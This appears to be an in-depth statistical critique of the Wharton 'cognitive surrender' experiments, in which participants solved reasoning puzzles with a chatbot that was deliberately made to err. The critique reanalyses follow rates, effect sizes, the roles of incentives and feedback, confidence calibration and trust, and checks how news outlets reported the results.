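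Shaw and Nave give the figure a 95% confidence interval of 75.9% to 83.4%, which is about as wide as it would be if the 440 consultations came from 440 different people. But they came from at most 238 people, many of whom must have consulted the chatbot more than once, and a person who follows it once is probably more likely to follow it again. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger, though not enough to change the overall conclusion.

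News coverage left out most of these details. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that participants accepted incorrect answers 80% of the time, without mentioning that many participants had not asked for an answer. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* attributed both follow rates to the 1,372 participants in all the experiments combined, as Gizmodo had.

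Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, correctly matched the larger total with the pooled rate of 73.2%, but didn't mention that this rate also covers only trials on which people consulted the chatbot.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* came closest, because it tied the two follow rates to the experiment with 359 people, although only 238 of them could follow the chatbot's answers. It also reported that over 50% of participants chose to use the chatbot, but the paper's figure is the share of trials in which they used it. If everyone used the chatbot on about half of their puzzles, the share of trials would be about 50% and the share of people 100%.

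Even Shaw rounded up the 79.8% figure, telling Knowledge at Wharton that people adopted wrong answers "over 80%" of the time. The difference is trivial, and Shaw did say that this happened once people had consulted ChatGPT, a condition most reports left out.

### How accuracy followed the chatbot

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a gain of 25.2 percentage points and a loss of 14.3. The paper's abstract puts the loss at 15. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

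Unlike the follow rates, these percentages count every trial, including those in which the person didn't use the chatbot, which makes them the most reliable results in the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned who had a chatbot and whether it would be right about a given puzzle, so differences in people's ability or in the puzzles' difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap. If they had instead compared people who asked the chatbot with people who didn't, any difference might have come from the kind of person who asks.

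Counting every trial also understates the chatbot's effect, because people didn't open it on about half of them. For every 100 trials on which the chatbot was accurate, people gave about 71 right answers. About 50 of those came from following the chatbot. Since overriding a correct chatbot always produces a wrong answer, the other 21 must have come from the 46 trials on which people didn't open it, an accuracy of about 45%. The estimate for faulty trials is less exact, because some people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer for another wrong one, but accuracy on the unopened trials was at least 44%. Both figures are close to the 45.8% that people scored unaided. An unopened chatbot seems to have made little difference, and nearly all of the rise and fall in accuracy came from the trials on which people consulted it.

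On The Capitol Forum's call, Nave treated the loss as the key finding, because it means that people did worse with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. Nave gave the gain less weight, since people should do better with a tool that gives good advice, whether or not they scrutinise it.

That holds for the faulty trials but not for the experiment as a whole. If half of the trials were faulty, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of their problems overall, slightly more than the 45.8% solved by people without it. Someone who copied all of the chatbot's answers would have scored 50%.

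The figures also give a rough estimate of how often a chatbot would have to be right to improve these people's accuracy. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, expected accuracy is 31.5 + 39.5*q* per cent, because accuracy is 31.5% when it is always wrong and 39.5 points higher when it is always right. This equals 45.8%, the accuracy without a chatbot, when *q* = 0.36. Access to any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would therefore have raised accuracy on average, assuming that people treated it as they treated this one.

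If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the formula would give an accuracy of 69%, whereas people could reach 95% by copying every answer. Most of that shortfall would come from people who didn't ask the chatbot, so on a test it nearly always passes, people would lose more points by working independently than by surrendering. The researchers chose the error rate in the experiment to produce plenty of faulty trials to study, and it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT gets such puzzles wrong. The experiment also measured only points, and people may have other reasons to think for themselves.

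### What a Cohen's h of 0.81 means

Shaw and Nave report an effect size of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.91), measured as Cohen's *h*. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two percentages and gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives an *h* of 0.20, while a rise from 85% to 95% gives 0.34. Both are rises of 10 percentage points, but the first removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second removes two-thirds.

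The formula converts each proportion *p* to 2 × arcsin(√*p*) and subtracts one result from the other. The proportion 0.710 becomes 2.00 and 0.315 becomes 1.19, so *h* is 0.81. The largest possible value is about 3.14, for a rise from 0% to 100%. Jacob Cohen, the statistician who devised the measure, gave a rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so by that rule this effect is large.

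The paper's pooled analysis of all the experiments gives an *h* of 0.83 for this same experiment. The difference is probably due to a small online sample included in the pooled data. The researchers collected that sample to check that the results held outside the laboratory, and left it out of the main results.

The choice of which two percentages go into the formula matters more. The effect size of 0.81 compares trials where the chatbot was right with trials where it was wrong, and leaves out the unaided baseline. Measured from that baseline, the gain from a right chatbot is about 0.52 and the loss from a wrong one is about 0.29. Nearly two-thirds of the effect that the paper presents as the signature of cognitive surrender is therefore improvement, which Nave would expect from anyone with a good tool. The loss, which Nave calls the key finding, is a small to medium effect on the same scale.

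The paper's use of the full gap between accurate and faulty trials is reasonable. People who accept whatever a chatbot tells them will accept its right answers too, so the gap shows how closely they follow it. But a careful person who reads a correct explanation, checks it and is convinced will also do better on accurate trials. The 0.81 includes people like that, so it better measures how much the chatbot's answers mattered than how little people thought.

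### The limits of one kind of puzzle on one afternoon

One limit Shaw and Nave list is that the experiment took place under controlled conditions, which help isolate causes but make it less certain that people act the same way elsewhere. Participants worked in cubicles and could not ask a friend, come back the next day, or look up the answer somewhere else. Shaw and Nave suggest follow-up studies of financial apps, online health platforms and shopping recommendations, where people have habits, other sources of advice and something to lose.

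They also used only the CRT, which they say captures "a specific form of cognition", and they propose tests with probabilities, everyday decisions and moral judgments. The choice of puzzle could push the follow rate in either direction. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people were already inclined to give, so they put up little resistance. Surely fewer people would have followed a chatbot that claimed the lily pads needed 300 days. On the other hand, every puzzle had a right answer that a person could verify in a minute with no outside knowledge. Verifying a chatbot's reply about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease may be much harder, and more errors might slip through.

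Each person took part in only one session, so Shaw and Nave also leave open whether trust grows or fades with experience, and whether people learn to catch errors over time. Participants had little chance to learn in this experiment because they never found out whether their answers were right. Someone the chatbot misled on the first puzzle therefore had no particular reason to be warier on the second. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers and were under no time pressure.

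## The second and third Wharton experiments: time limits, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave added a time limit in their second experiment, and payment and feedback in their third. They expected the time limit to make people rely more on the chatbot, because it leaves less time for System 2 thinking. They expected payment and feedback to make people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Both experiments used the same puzzles and secretly manipulated chatbot as the first, but had no separate group without the chatbot. Each participant worked alone on one puzzle, at a random point in the sequence, and had the chatbot for the other six. The unaided baselines therefore rest on a single answer per person, and their standard errors are about twice as large as in the first experiment.

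### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment had 485 participants, 138 in the laboratory and 347 recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid volunteers. Of these, 228 had a 30-second countdown on every puzzle, and the other 257 had no time limit. Without the chatbot, people solved 46.9% of the puzzles with unlimited time and 32.6% with the countdown.

People with a time limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of the puzzles where they could, compared with 53.9% for people without one. Once they had opened it, they followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the limit. The rate for right answers dropped further, from 80.3% to 67.4%, so people with a time limit accepted right answers slightly less often than wrong ones. The difference between the two drops could be chance, since the statistical test did not find it reliable. But it would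 make sense if people with little time fell back on their first thought, because the chatbot's wrong answers agreed with that thought and its right answers contradicted it.

Using the chatbot also takes time. A person had 30 seconds to read the puzzle, put it to the chatbot, read the reply and type in an answer. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some errors may come from people who had the right answer on the screen but didn't enter it in time.

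To see who the time limit affected, Shaw and Nave divided participants by how often they used the chatbot. They called the 315 people who used it on two or more puzzles "AI-Users" and the 170 who used it once or never "Independents". The two groups had almost identical average scores on the short intelligence test.

| Share of puzzles solved | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
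| Independents, on puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Frequent users, accurate trials | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, faulty trials | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Independents did about as well as people without a chatbot, and their accuracy did not reliably depend on whether the chatbot was right, as one would expect of people who rarely read its answers. Frequent users were about 60 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, with or without the time limit.

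Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot "buffers" the effects of time pressure. This is clearly true in one sense, since frequent users with a correct chatbot and 30 seconds solved 71.3% of the puzzles, while people working alone with unlimited time solved 46.9%. The time limit also lowered the frequent users' accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 14.3 points for people working alone.

But a buffer should also make the chatbot more helpful when time is short, and there is little sign of that. Without the time limit, frequent users with a correct chatbot had 7.98 times the unaided odds of a right answer, compared with 7.94 times with the limit. The groups also depended on what people did during the experiment, so the countdown may have affected who became a frequent user. Someone who would have opened the chatbot twice without the limit might open it only once with it and count as an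 Independent.

Including every participant avoids this problem. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when they had a correct one. The chatbot's correct answers helped hurried people about as much as they helped everyone else, and its wrong answers hurt both groups about equally.

### Twenty cents and a right-or-wrong message

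For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific. One group received $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned whether each answer was right immediately after submitting it. The other group received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback. Everyone rated their confidence after each puzzle rather than once at the end. The paper lists 238 people in the first group and 212 in the second, but its percentages and standard errors fit only if these numbers are swapped. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results.

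With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot on faulty trials overrode its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them. They also accepted more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they hadn't simply lost trust in it. The gap between the override rates for wrong and right answers grew from 7.6 points to 34.5. People had become much better at telling good advice from bad, which is the strongest evidence for Shaw and Nave's claim that payment and feedback reduce surrender.

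Dolan reported in PsyPost that the override rate doubled, but left out a result that affects how to interpret the increase. People who got payment and feedback also did much better on the puzzles without the chatbot, solving 64.2% compared with 42.4%.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong answers, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% | +22.3 |
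| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 |
| Accuracy on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 |
| Accuracy on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 |
| Gain from a correct chatbot | 26.1 points | 16.8 points | −9.3 |
| Loss from a faulty chatbot | 11.7 points | 18.7 points | +7.0 |

The last two rows compare accuracy with the chatbot to accuracy without it in the same condition. When the chatbot was wrong, people with payment and feedback got more puzzles right than people without them, but they fell further below what they could do alone.

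Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 21.8 points among people working alone and by 12.5 points among people with a correct chatbot. Accuracy was highest when people had a correct chatbot as well as payment and feedback, but the chatbot did not increase the gain from payment and feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that an accurate chatbot "amplified incentive gains".

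### More overrides and a larger loss

With payment and feedback, people rejected twice as many wrong answers but still lost more from them, because they would also have done better without reading those answers. The override rate doesn't reflect that improvement, since it measures only what people do after reading a wrong answer.

When people in the pooled data consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those without payment and feedback still answered about 18 of every 100 questions correctly. That is 24 fewer than the 42 or so they would have solved at their unaided accuracy. People with payment and feedback got about 37 right, twice as many, but that is 27 fewer than the 64 or so they would have solved at their unaided accuracy. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often, but they lost more on average each time they accepted one, because they were more likely to have solved the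 problem on their own.

More generally, if people solve a share *u* of the puzzles alone and end up right in a share *r* of consultations with a faulty chatbot, they lose *u* − *r* right answers per consultation on average. If they consult it on a share *c* of faulty trials, the overall loss is *c* × (*u* − *r*). Payment and feedback can therefore reduce the loss only if they raise *r* by more than *u*, or make people consult the chatbot less. Judging by the standard errors Shaw and Nave report, both groups seem to have consulted it on somewhat more than half of the puzzles. The formula assumes that people consult the chatbot on puzzles of average difficulty. If they mostly ask about the hard ones, both losses are smaller, but the same reasoning applies.

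The 7.0-point increase in the loss could easily be due to chance, because the reported standard errors imply a margin of roughly ten points either way. The pooled analysis suggests a smaller increase of 3.7 points. As a proportion of the puzzles people could solve alone, the loss barely changed, from 28% without payment and feedback to 29% with them. The safer conclusion is that there is no evidence that payment and feedback reduced the harm done by a faulty chatbot, measured against having no chatbot.

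Whether payment and feedback "reduce cognitive surrender" therefore depends on what the claim covers. If surrender means copying a wrong answer after reading it, they reduced it from 80.0% of consultations to 57.7%. Someone deciding whether to give people a chatbot would care more about whether it makes their answers less accurate. To do as well with this chatbot as alone, people without payment and feedback needed it to be right about 31% of the time, compared with about 53% for people who had them. It was right about half the time, which raised the first group's accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6% but left the second group at 63.3%, slightly below the 64.2% they managed alone.

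### Was it the money or the feedback?

Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Separating their effects would have taken two more groups, one with only payment and one with only feedback. The paper mostly refers to the combination, but on The Capitol Forum's call Shaw described the experiment as paying people more for each correct answer and didn't mention the feedback.

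Payment alone usually does little for scores on the CRT. *Cognitive reflection test*, a meta-study that Kujal co-wrote, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found that payment had no effect. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, looked only at studies that directly compared paid and unpaid groups, and found a small improvement of 0.21 standard deviations. If scores on a seven-puzzle test had a standard deviation of two puzzles, this improvement would be 0.42 of a puzzle, or 6 percentage points, compared with the unaided improvement of 21.8 points in the Wharton experiment.

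Larger payments don't seem to help much either. In Enke, Gneezy and colleagues' *Cognitive Biases*, 1,236 college students in Nairobi worked for no payment, a normal laboratory payment or a very large one on tasks that included intuitive reasoning. The very large payments made them take 40% longer but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

Feedback therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement. When someone answers a puzzle with the first number that comes to mind and immediately sees that it is wrong, they learn that these puzzles contain traps. Since the puzzle without the chatbot came at a random point, people had on average received feedback on three others before reaching it. Ngai and Gilbert's experiments with reminders also suggest that feedback matters, because practice improved people's choices only when they saw their real scores. Some people may also have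 looked up the answers. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, but nobody was watching them, and those paid for right answers had more reason to break the rule.

Feedback could also have reduced people's trust in the chatbot. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps distinguish surrender from ordinary deference, because people who defer because they believe the chatbot is accurate should defer less after seeing its errors. But deference did weaken, and people had few chances to learn. The chatbot gave wrong answers on about three of the six puzzles for which each person could use it, so people who consulted it a little over half the time would have read fewer than two wrong answers. It is hard to say how much trust a sensible person should lose after two mistakes, particularly if the chatbot was right on other puzzles.

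Other researchers have tested payment without feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In three of their experiments (812, 843 and 853 participants), some people gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Each experiment also had groups without AI advice, so the loss can be calculated as in the Wharton study.

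In these experiments, the loss from AI advice fell when money was at stake, from 18 points to 16 in the first, from 17 to 11 in the second and from 20 to 13 in the third. Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points among people with AI advice. Among people without it, accuracy rose by 5 points in the first experiment and hardly changed in the other two. This fits the formula above, because thinking harder does not help people much with a film detail they don't remember. Payment could therefore raise *r* without raising *u* much. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake also asked for it less often. Out of six questions, the average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. The possibility of losing money may also have contributed, since wrong answers in the Wharton experiment cost nothing.

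A study from Google DeepMind had results more like those of the Wharton experiment. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check whether sentences written by AI were factually accurate, sometimes with the help of an AI fact-checker. The study focused on sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence, and offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, people who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone, although the instructions had warned them that it could make mistakes.

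Payment for right answers may not be enough because it rewards a copied answer as much as one that a person has worked out. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a condition for when a rational person will accept an AI's answer:

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − effort / (reward + penalty)

Here *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that the AI and the person working alone would be right, and effort is the cost to the person of solving the problem, expressed in money. The higher this cost is relative to what is at stake, the further the AI's chance of being right can fall below the person's before copying it stops being worthwhile.

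In the third Wharton experiment the reward was 20 cents, leaving aside the lottery, and there was no penalty. If a person had a 64.2% chance of solving a puzzle and the chatbot was right half the time, working it out would earn them just under 3 cents more on average than copying (14.2% of 20 cents). Anyone for whom avoiding the effort was worth more than that would do better to copy, even knowing exactly how unreliable the chatbot was. Participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and those who assumed it was nearly always right had even less reason to work. Some of the remaining surrender may therefore be a reasonable response to small stakes.

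Holstein and colleagues suggest paying extra when people solve a problem correctly by themselves. They tested this with 180 people who identified distorted images. A bonus available only on images where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When the bonus applied to every image, some people became less accurate because they were trying to earn it.

### All 9,593 trials together

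Shaw and Nave also combined data from the three experiments and the small online sample from the first, which gave 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The odds of a right answer were 16.07 times as high on accurate trials as on faulty ones (95% confidence interval 11.50 to 22.46). The odds ratio was 15.50 under ordinary conditions, 14.28 under time pressure and 11.05 with payment and feedback. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 6.48 to 18.83, so payment and feedback may not have reduced the ratio.

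The difference between trials with accurate AI and trials with faulty AI appeared in all three experiments, in the laboratory and online (Cohen's *h* = 0.83, 0.86 and 0.78). Shaw fairly summarized the pooled results on The Capitol Forum's call: time pressure and payment "shifted around the baseline", but the AI still dictated performance.

Shaw and Nave also point out that the chatbot's accuracy mattered much more than time pressure (odds ratio 0.42) or payment and feedback (odds ratio 3.45). But the size of each effect depends on how strong the experimenters made the manipulation. A ten-second limit would presumably have had a larger effect than a 30-second one, and the chatbot's accuracy could hardly have varied more, since it gave either the right answer or the most tempting wrong one.

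The researchers also describe a "dose–response relationship", in which people who used the chatbot more often had scores that followed its accuracy more closely. Participants chose how often to consult it, so the researchers did not assign these doses. Some of the relationship is also automatic, because the chatbot's answers can affect a person only on the puzzles where they open it.

The pooled odds ratio is a poor test of whether payment and feedback protect people because, like Cohen's *h*, it leaves out the unaided baseline. In the third experiment, the gap between accurate and faulty trials was 37.8 points without payment and feedback and 35.5 points with them. The gap barely changed because, relative to the unaided baseline, the gain from a correct chatbot shrank by about as much as the loss from a faulty one grew.

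## Trust and confidence in the Wharton experiments

In the Wharton experiments, trust means a participant's opinion of AI, and confidence means how sure the participant is of their own answers. Shaw and Nave report that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence. Separately, they report that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. The main text of the paper reports no test of whether high trust in AI inflates confidence. A reader who skims Dolan's PsyPost article could easily conclude that trust inflates confidence, because the headline says that high trust leaves people vulnerable to surrender and the text correctly attributes the extra confidence to having the chatbot.

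Some researchers use "confidence in AI" to mean trust, which makes it easy to confuse with people's confidence in their own answers. *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, for example, cites a finding that workers with higher confidence in generative AI did less critical thinking. That finding doesn't show how sure the workers were of their own conclusions. The two can differ a lot. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who made decisions with an AI's help rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 and in the AI's answers at 3.41.

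### How much confidence rose

In the first experiment, overall confidence on a slider from 0 to 100 averaged 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that access to the chatbot caused the increase. The increase was about half a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = 0.54), a medium-sized effect and far smaller than the "2x more confident" in ProPakistani's headline.

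The paper's abstract says that using the chatbot increased confidence "even following errors". The phrase seems to rest on a test of whether people were less confident when the chatbot had been wrong on more of their puzzles. They were not significantly less confident, but there may have been too little data to detect a difference. Participants in the first experiment never learned that they had made errors, so the phrase can't mean that they stayed confident after seeing a mistake.

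A better test is to compare the fall in confidence with the fall in scores, and it shows that people's confidence responded too little to the chatbot's errors. Accuracy was 39.5 percentage points lower on faulty trials than on accurate ones, so each additional faulty trial out of seven lowered a person's expected score by 39.5 / 7 = 5.6 points. Confidence fell by an estimated 1.1 points per faulty trial, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6. Even a fall of 2.9 points would be only about half the fall in scores.

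The second experiment can't show whether access to the chatbot raised confidence, because every participant had access and gave one overall rating at the end. Shaw and Nave nevertheless write that confidence in the third experiment matched a pattern in the first two.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer before getting any feedback on it. Their confidence averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 on the one puzzle without it. It did not reliably differ between trials where the chatbot was accurate and trials where it was faulty. The 4.7-point rise includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If they opened it about half the time and felt no surer than usual on the other puzzles, their confidence rose by about 9 points when they opened it. The effect of reading an answer could be larger still if people mostly asked about puzzles that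 made them feel unsure.

The chatbot's wrong answers matched many people's first thought, so they may have reassured people by seeming to confirm it. Its right answers may have reassured people because they came with an explanation that made sense. Shaw and Nave did not test this.

Payment and feedback raised accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot by about 14 points, but confidence did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The gap between how well people did and how well they thought they had done must therefore have narrowed, a more encouraging effect that the paper doesn't point out.

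### Well-calibrated confidence when half the advice is wrong

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. The table treats the slider ratings as percentages in this sense, although participants may not have meant them literally. Shaw and Nave don't give separate averages for accurate and faulty trials in the third experiment, so the last two rows use 82.2 for both.

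| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no chatbot | 65.3 | 45.8% | 20 points |
| First experiment, chatbot available | 77.0 | 51.3% | 26 points |
| Third experiment, no chatbot | 77.5 | 52.7% | 25 points |
| Third experiment, chatbot available | 82.2 | 56.1% | 26 points |
| Third experiment, accurate trials | about 82 | 74.4% | about 8 points |
| Third experiment, faulty trials | about 82 | 37.7% | about 45 points |

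People were overconfident even without AI. The chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 6 points in the first experiment but by only about 1 point in the third, where average confidence and accuracy rose by similar amounts. More seriously, people were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped.

How confident participants should have been depends on what they knew about the chatbot's accuracy. Someone who knew it was right half the time and copied every answer should have reported 50% confidence on every puzzle. Those ratings would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to rely on.

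Now take someone with an opinion of their own, who is choosing between 24 and 47 days for the lily pads and gives the chatbot's answer a 30% chance of being right before reading it. Bayes' rule says how far the chatbot's reply should change this:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the chatbot is right / chance that it is wrong)

The old odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the chatbot is right half the time, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same, so its verdict should not make the person more confident. If it is right nine times out of ten, the fraction is 9 and the new odds are 3.86, a probability of 79%.

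The second result is close to the confidence people reported. Many participants had probably found chatbots right much more than half the time. The experiment's deception therefore caused part of their overconfidence, and a person with sensible expectations could have made the same mistake.

But participants could also check the chatbot's answer, and doing so would have left them nearly certain that 47 was right and 24 was wrong. If many had checked successfully, accuracy on faulty trials would have been much higher than 37.7%, and those who remained unsure would have given lower ratings.

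In the third experiment, people's confidence was still a guide to whether their answers were right, but a weak one. Ten more points of confidence in an answer went with 22% higher odds that it was right, after adjusting for whether the chatbot was accurate and whether people had payment and feedback. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, that means a 55% chance. If confidence had matched accuracy perfectly, ten more points would have meant a 60% chance, or 50% higher odds.

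### Who followed the wrong answers

In the questionnaires after the puzzles, three questions from an existing scale of trust in automated systems measured trust in AI. Five measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the first experiment only, another 15 measured need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. The short intelligence test used 13 questions to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

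Trust had the clearest results. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high for someone one standard deviation higher in trust. If a person with average trust followed 80% of the wrong answers they read, someone one standard deviation above average would follow about 93%, and someone one standard deviation below would follow about 54%. These percentages are rough because the ratio comes from the paper's statistical model.

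The table shows what each measure predicted, with odds ratios per standard deviation in brackets. The pooled column compares copying a wrong answer with rejecting it and giving the right one. Shaw and Nave's main text doesn't report these relationships separately for the third experiment.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Pooled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | More use (1.64), more following of wrong answers (3.47) | More use, more following of all answers (2.5) | More surrender (4.36) |
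| Need for cognition | Less use (0.65), no reliable link with following wrong answers | No reliable link with use or following | Less surrender (0.46) |
| Fluid intelligence | No reliable link with use, less following of wrong answers (0.23) | No reliable link with use or following | Less surrender (0.37) |

Dolan wrote that people who enjoy deep thinking rejected incorrect answers more often. The pooled result supports this, but the effect was not reliable in either the first or the second experiment. In the first, people with a higher need for cognition did better on faulty trials, perhaps mainly because they opened the chatbot less.

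The results for intelligence look even less consistent, with a large effect in the first experiment and none in the second. This may be partly because the second analysis combined right and wrong advice. If intelligent people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two tendencies could cancel out. The pooled result has a different problem. A person has to solve the puzzle to replace a wrong answer with the right one, and people who are good at puzzles will do this more often whatever they think of AI. Need for closure was associated with following the chatbot more once people had opened it (odds ratio 2.11), but not with using it more or with accuracy.

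A comparison in the second experiment also appears to contain a statistical mistake. Frequent users scored higher than Independents on trust (4.44 compared with 3.45) and lower on need for cognition (3.36 compared with 3.57). The paper reports both differences as overwhelmingly significant, but its tests have more than 2,200 degrees of freedom, and a comparison of 485 people can have at most 483. The analysis seems to have treated every trial as a separate person. When each person is counted once, the difference in trust is still clear, but the difference in need for cognition is borderline. The borderline result is consistent with the paper's regression, which found no reliable link between need for cognition and AI use.

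All of these results are correlations. Shaw and Nave write that higher trust "increased" surrender, but they did not change anyone's trust, and they measured it after people had used the chatbot. Someone who had copied several answers and thought they were right would have had a reason to rate AI as trustworthy. In the third experiment, some participants had also just received feedback that exposed the chatbot's mistakes. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that those who trusted and routinely used generative AI reported less reflection and critical thinking. It also did not vary trust, and it did not measure students' confidence in particular answers.

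### Does trust make people more confident?

People who trust AI may not end up more confident than others, even though they use it more and access to it raises confidence. Those who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who doubt themselves, as Ngai and Gilbert found with people who set reminders because they doubted their memory. Trusting users could then gain more confidence than others but start with less. Shaw and Nave could check this in the first experiment by seeing whether trust and confidence are more closely related among people with the chatbot than among people without it.

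Osmani offered another explanation, that participants were "borrowing the model's confidence" and treating it as their own. The Wharton experiments can't confirm this because they did not include a hesitant chatbot for comparison. An experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), provides some support. People's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it. If the same effect occurred in the Wharton experiments, even people with little trust in AI could have become more confident after reading a chatbot's firm answer.

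*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. The researchers asked students 30 reasoning questions with two possible answers each, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI. The AI argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers measured how far the student's confidence moved towards the AI's answer. A student who began 20% sure of their own answer and ended 70% sure of the AI's moved (20 + 70) / 2 = 45 points.

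| The AI's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers (123 people) | Students did not (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 48 points | 46 points |
| Right half the time | 30 points | 43 points |
| Always wrong | 19 points | 45 points |

When students learned the right answer after each discussion, a good record made the AI's next answer more convincing. Students also said they would be more likely to follow the always-right AI in real life (4.1 out of 7) than the always-wrong one (2.5). Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference to their confidence, although they noticed that the always-right AI made fewer mistakes.

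Students felt unsure about the fifth question in these experiments, which made them easy to persuade. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the AI and received feedback, those whose AI had always been right until then moved 61 points towards the wrong answer, and those whose AI had always been wrong moved 24. Without feedback, the shifts were 35 and 42 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

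These experiments support a limited version of the claim that trust raises confidence. People become surer of an AI's answer when they have seen that it is usually right. But Jones and colleagues varied the AI's record, not people's general trust in AI, and their measure combines switching to the AI's answer with feeling sure of it. Their participants relied heavily on the AI from the first question, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed its errors. Participants in the first Wharton experiment received no feedback, so much of their trust probably predated the experiment.

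Other experiments confirm that confidence can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues found that it nearly doubled when people had access to an AI that was almost always wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the discussion to 76% after it, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Some of that rise in confidence would have happened anyway, because the researchers picked questions on which each student's first rating was unusually low.

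## Whether accepting a wrong answer shows surrender

The 80% follow rate is the main evidence that people surrendered to the chatbot in the first Wharton experiment. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people working alone. Someone might have answered 24 days to the lily pad problem even without the chatbot. If they asked it and then typed 24, they look the same in the data as someone who gave up thinking. Shaw and Nave don't estimate how many of the people who followed the chatbot were like this, but their published figures allow a rough calculation.

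### How many would have been wrong anyway

A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, and people consulted it on 52.8% of faulty trials. Suppose it had no effect on the other 47.2%, where nobody read its answer. The whole fall then comes from the consultations, and accuracy on those must have dropped by

14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points.

To turn this into counts of right and wrong answers, suppose also that people would have solved 45.8% of the puzzles they asked about if they had worked alone.

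| Out of every 100 consultations of a faulty chatbot | Estimate without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46 | 19 |
| Wrong answers | 54 | 81 |
| Wrong answers that match the chatbot's | at most 54 | 80 |

On this estimate, about 27 of the 80 copied answers replaced what would have been a right answer. The other 53, or two-thirds, would have been wrong anyway, although some of those people might have made a different mistake.

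The assumption about unread answers is plausible, since an unopened chatbot made little difference on accurate trials either. If the assumption about which puzzles people asked about is wrong, and they mostly asked about hard ones, both figures for right answers would be lower, but the difference between them would still be 27.

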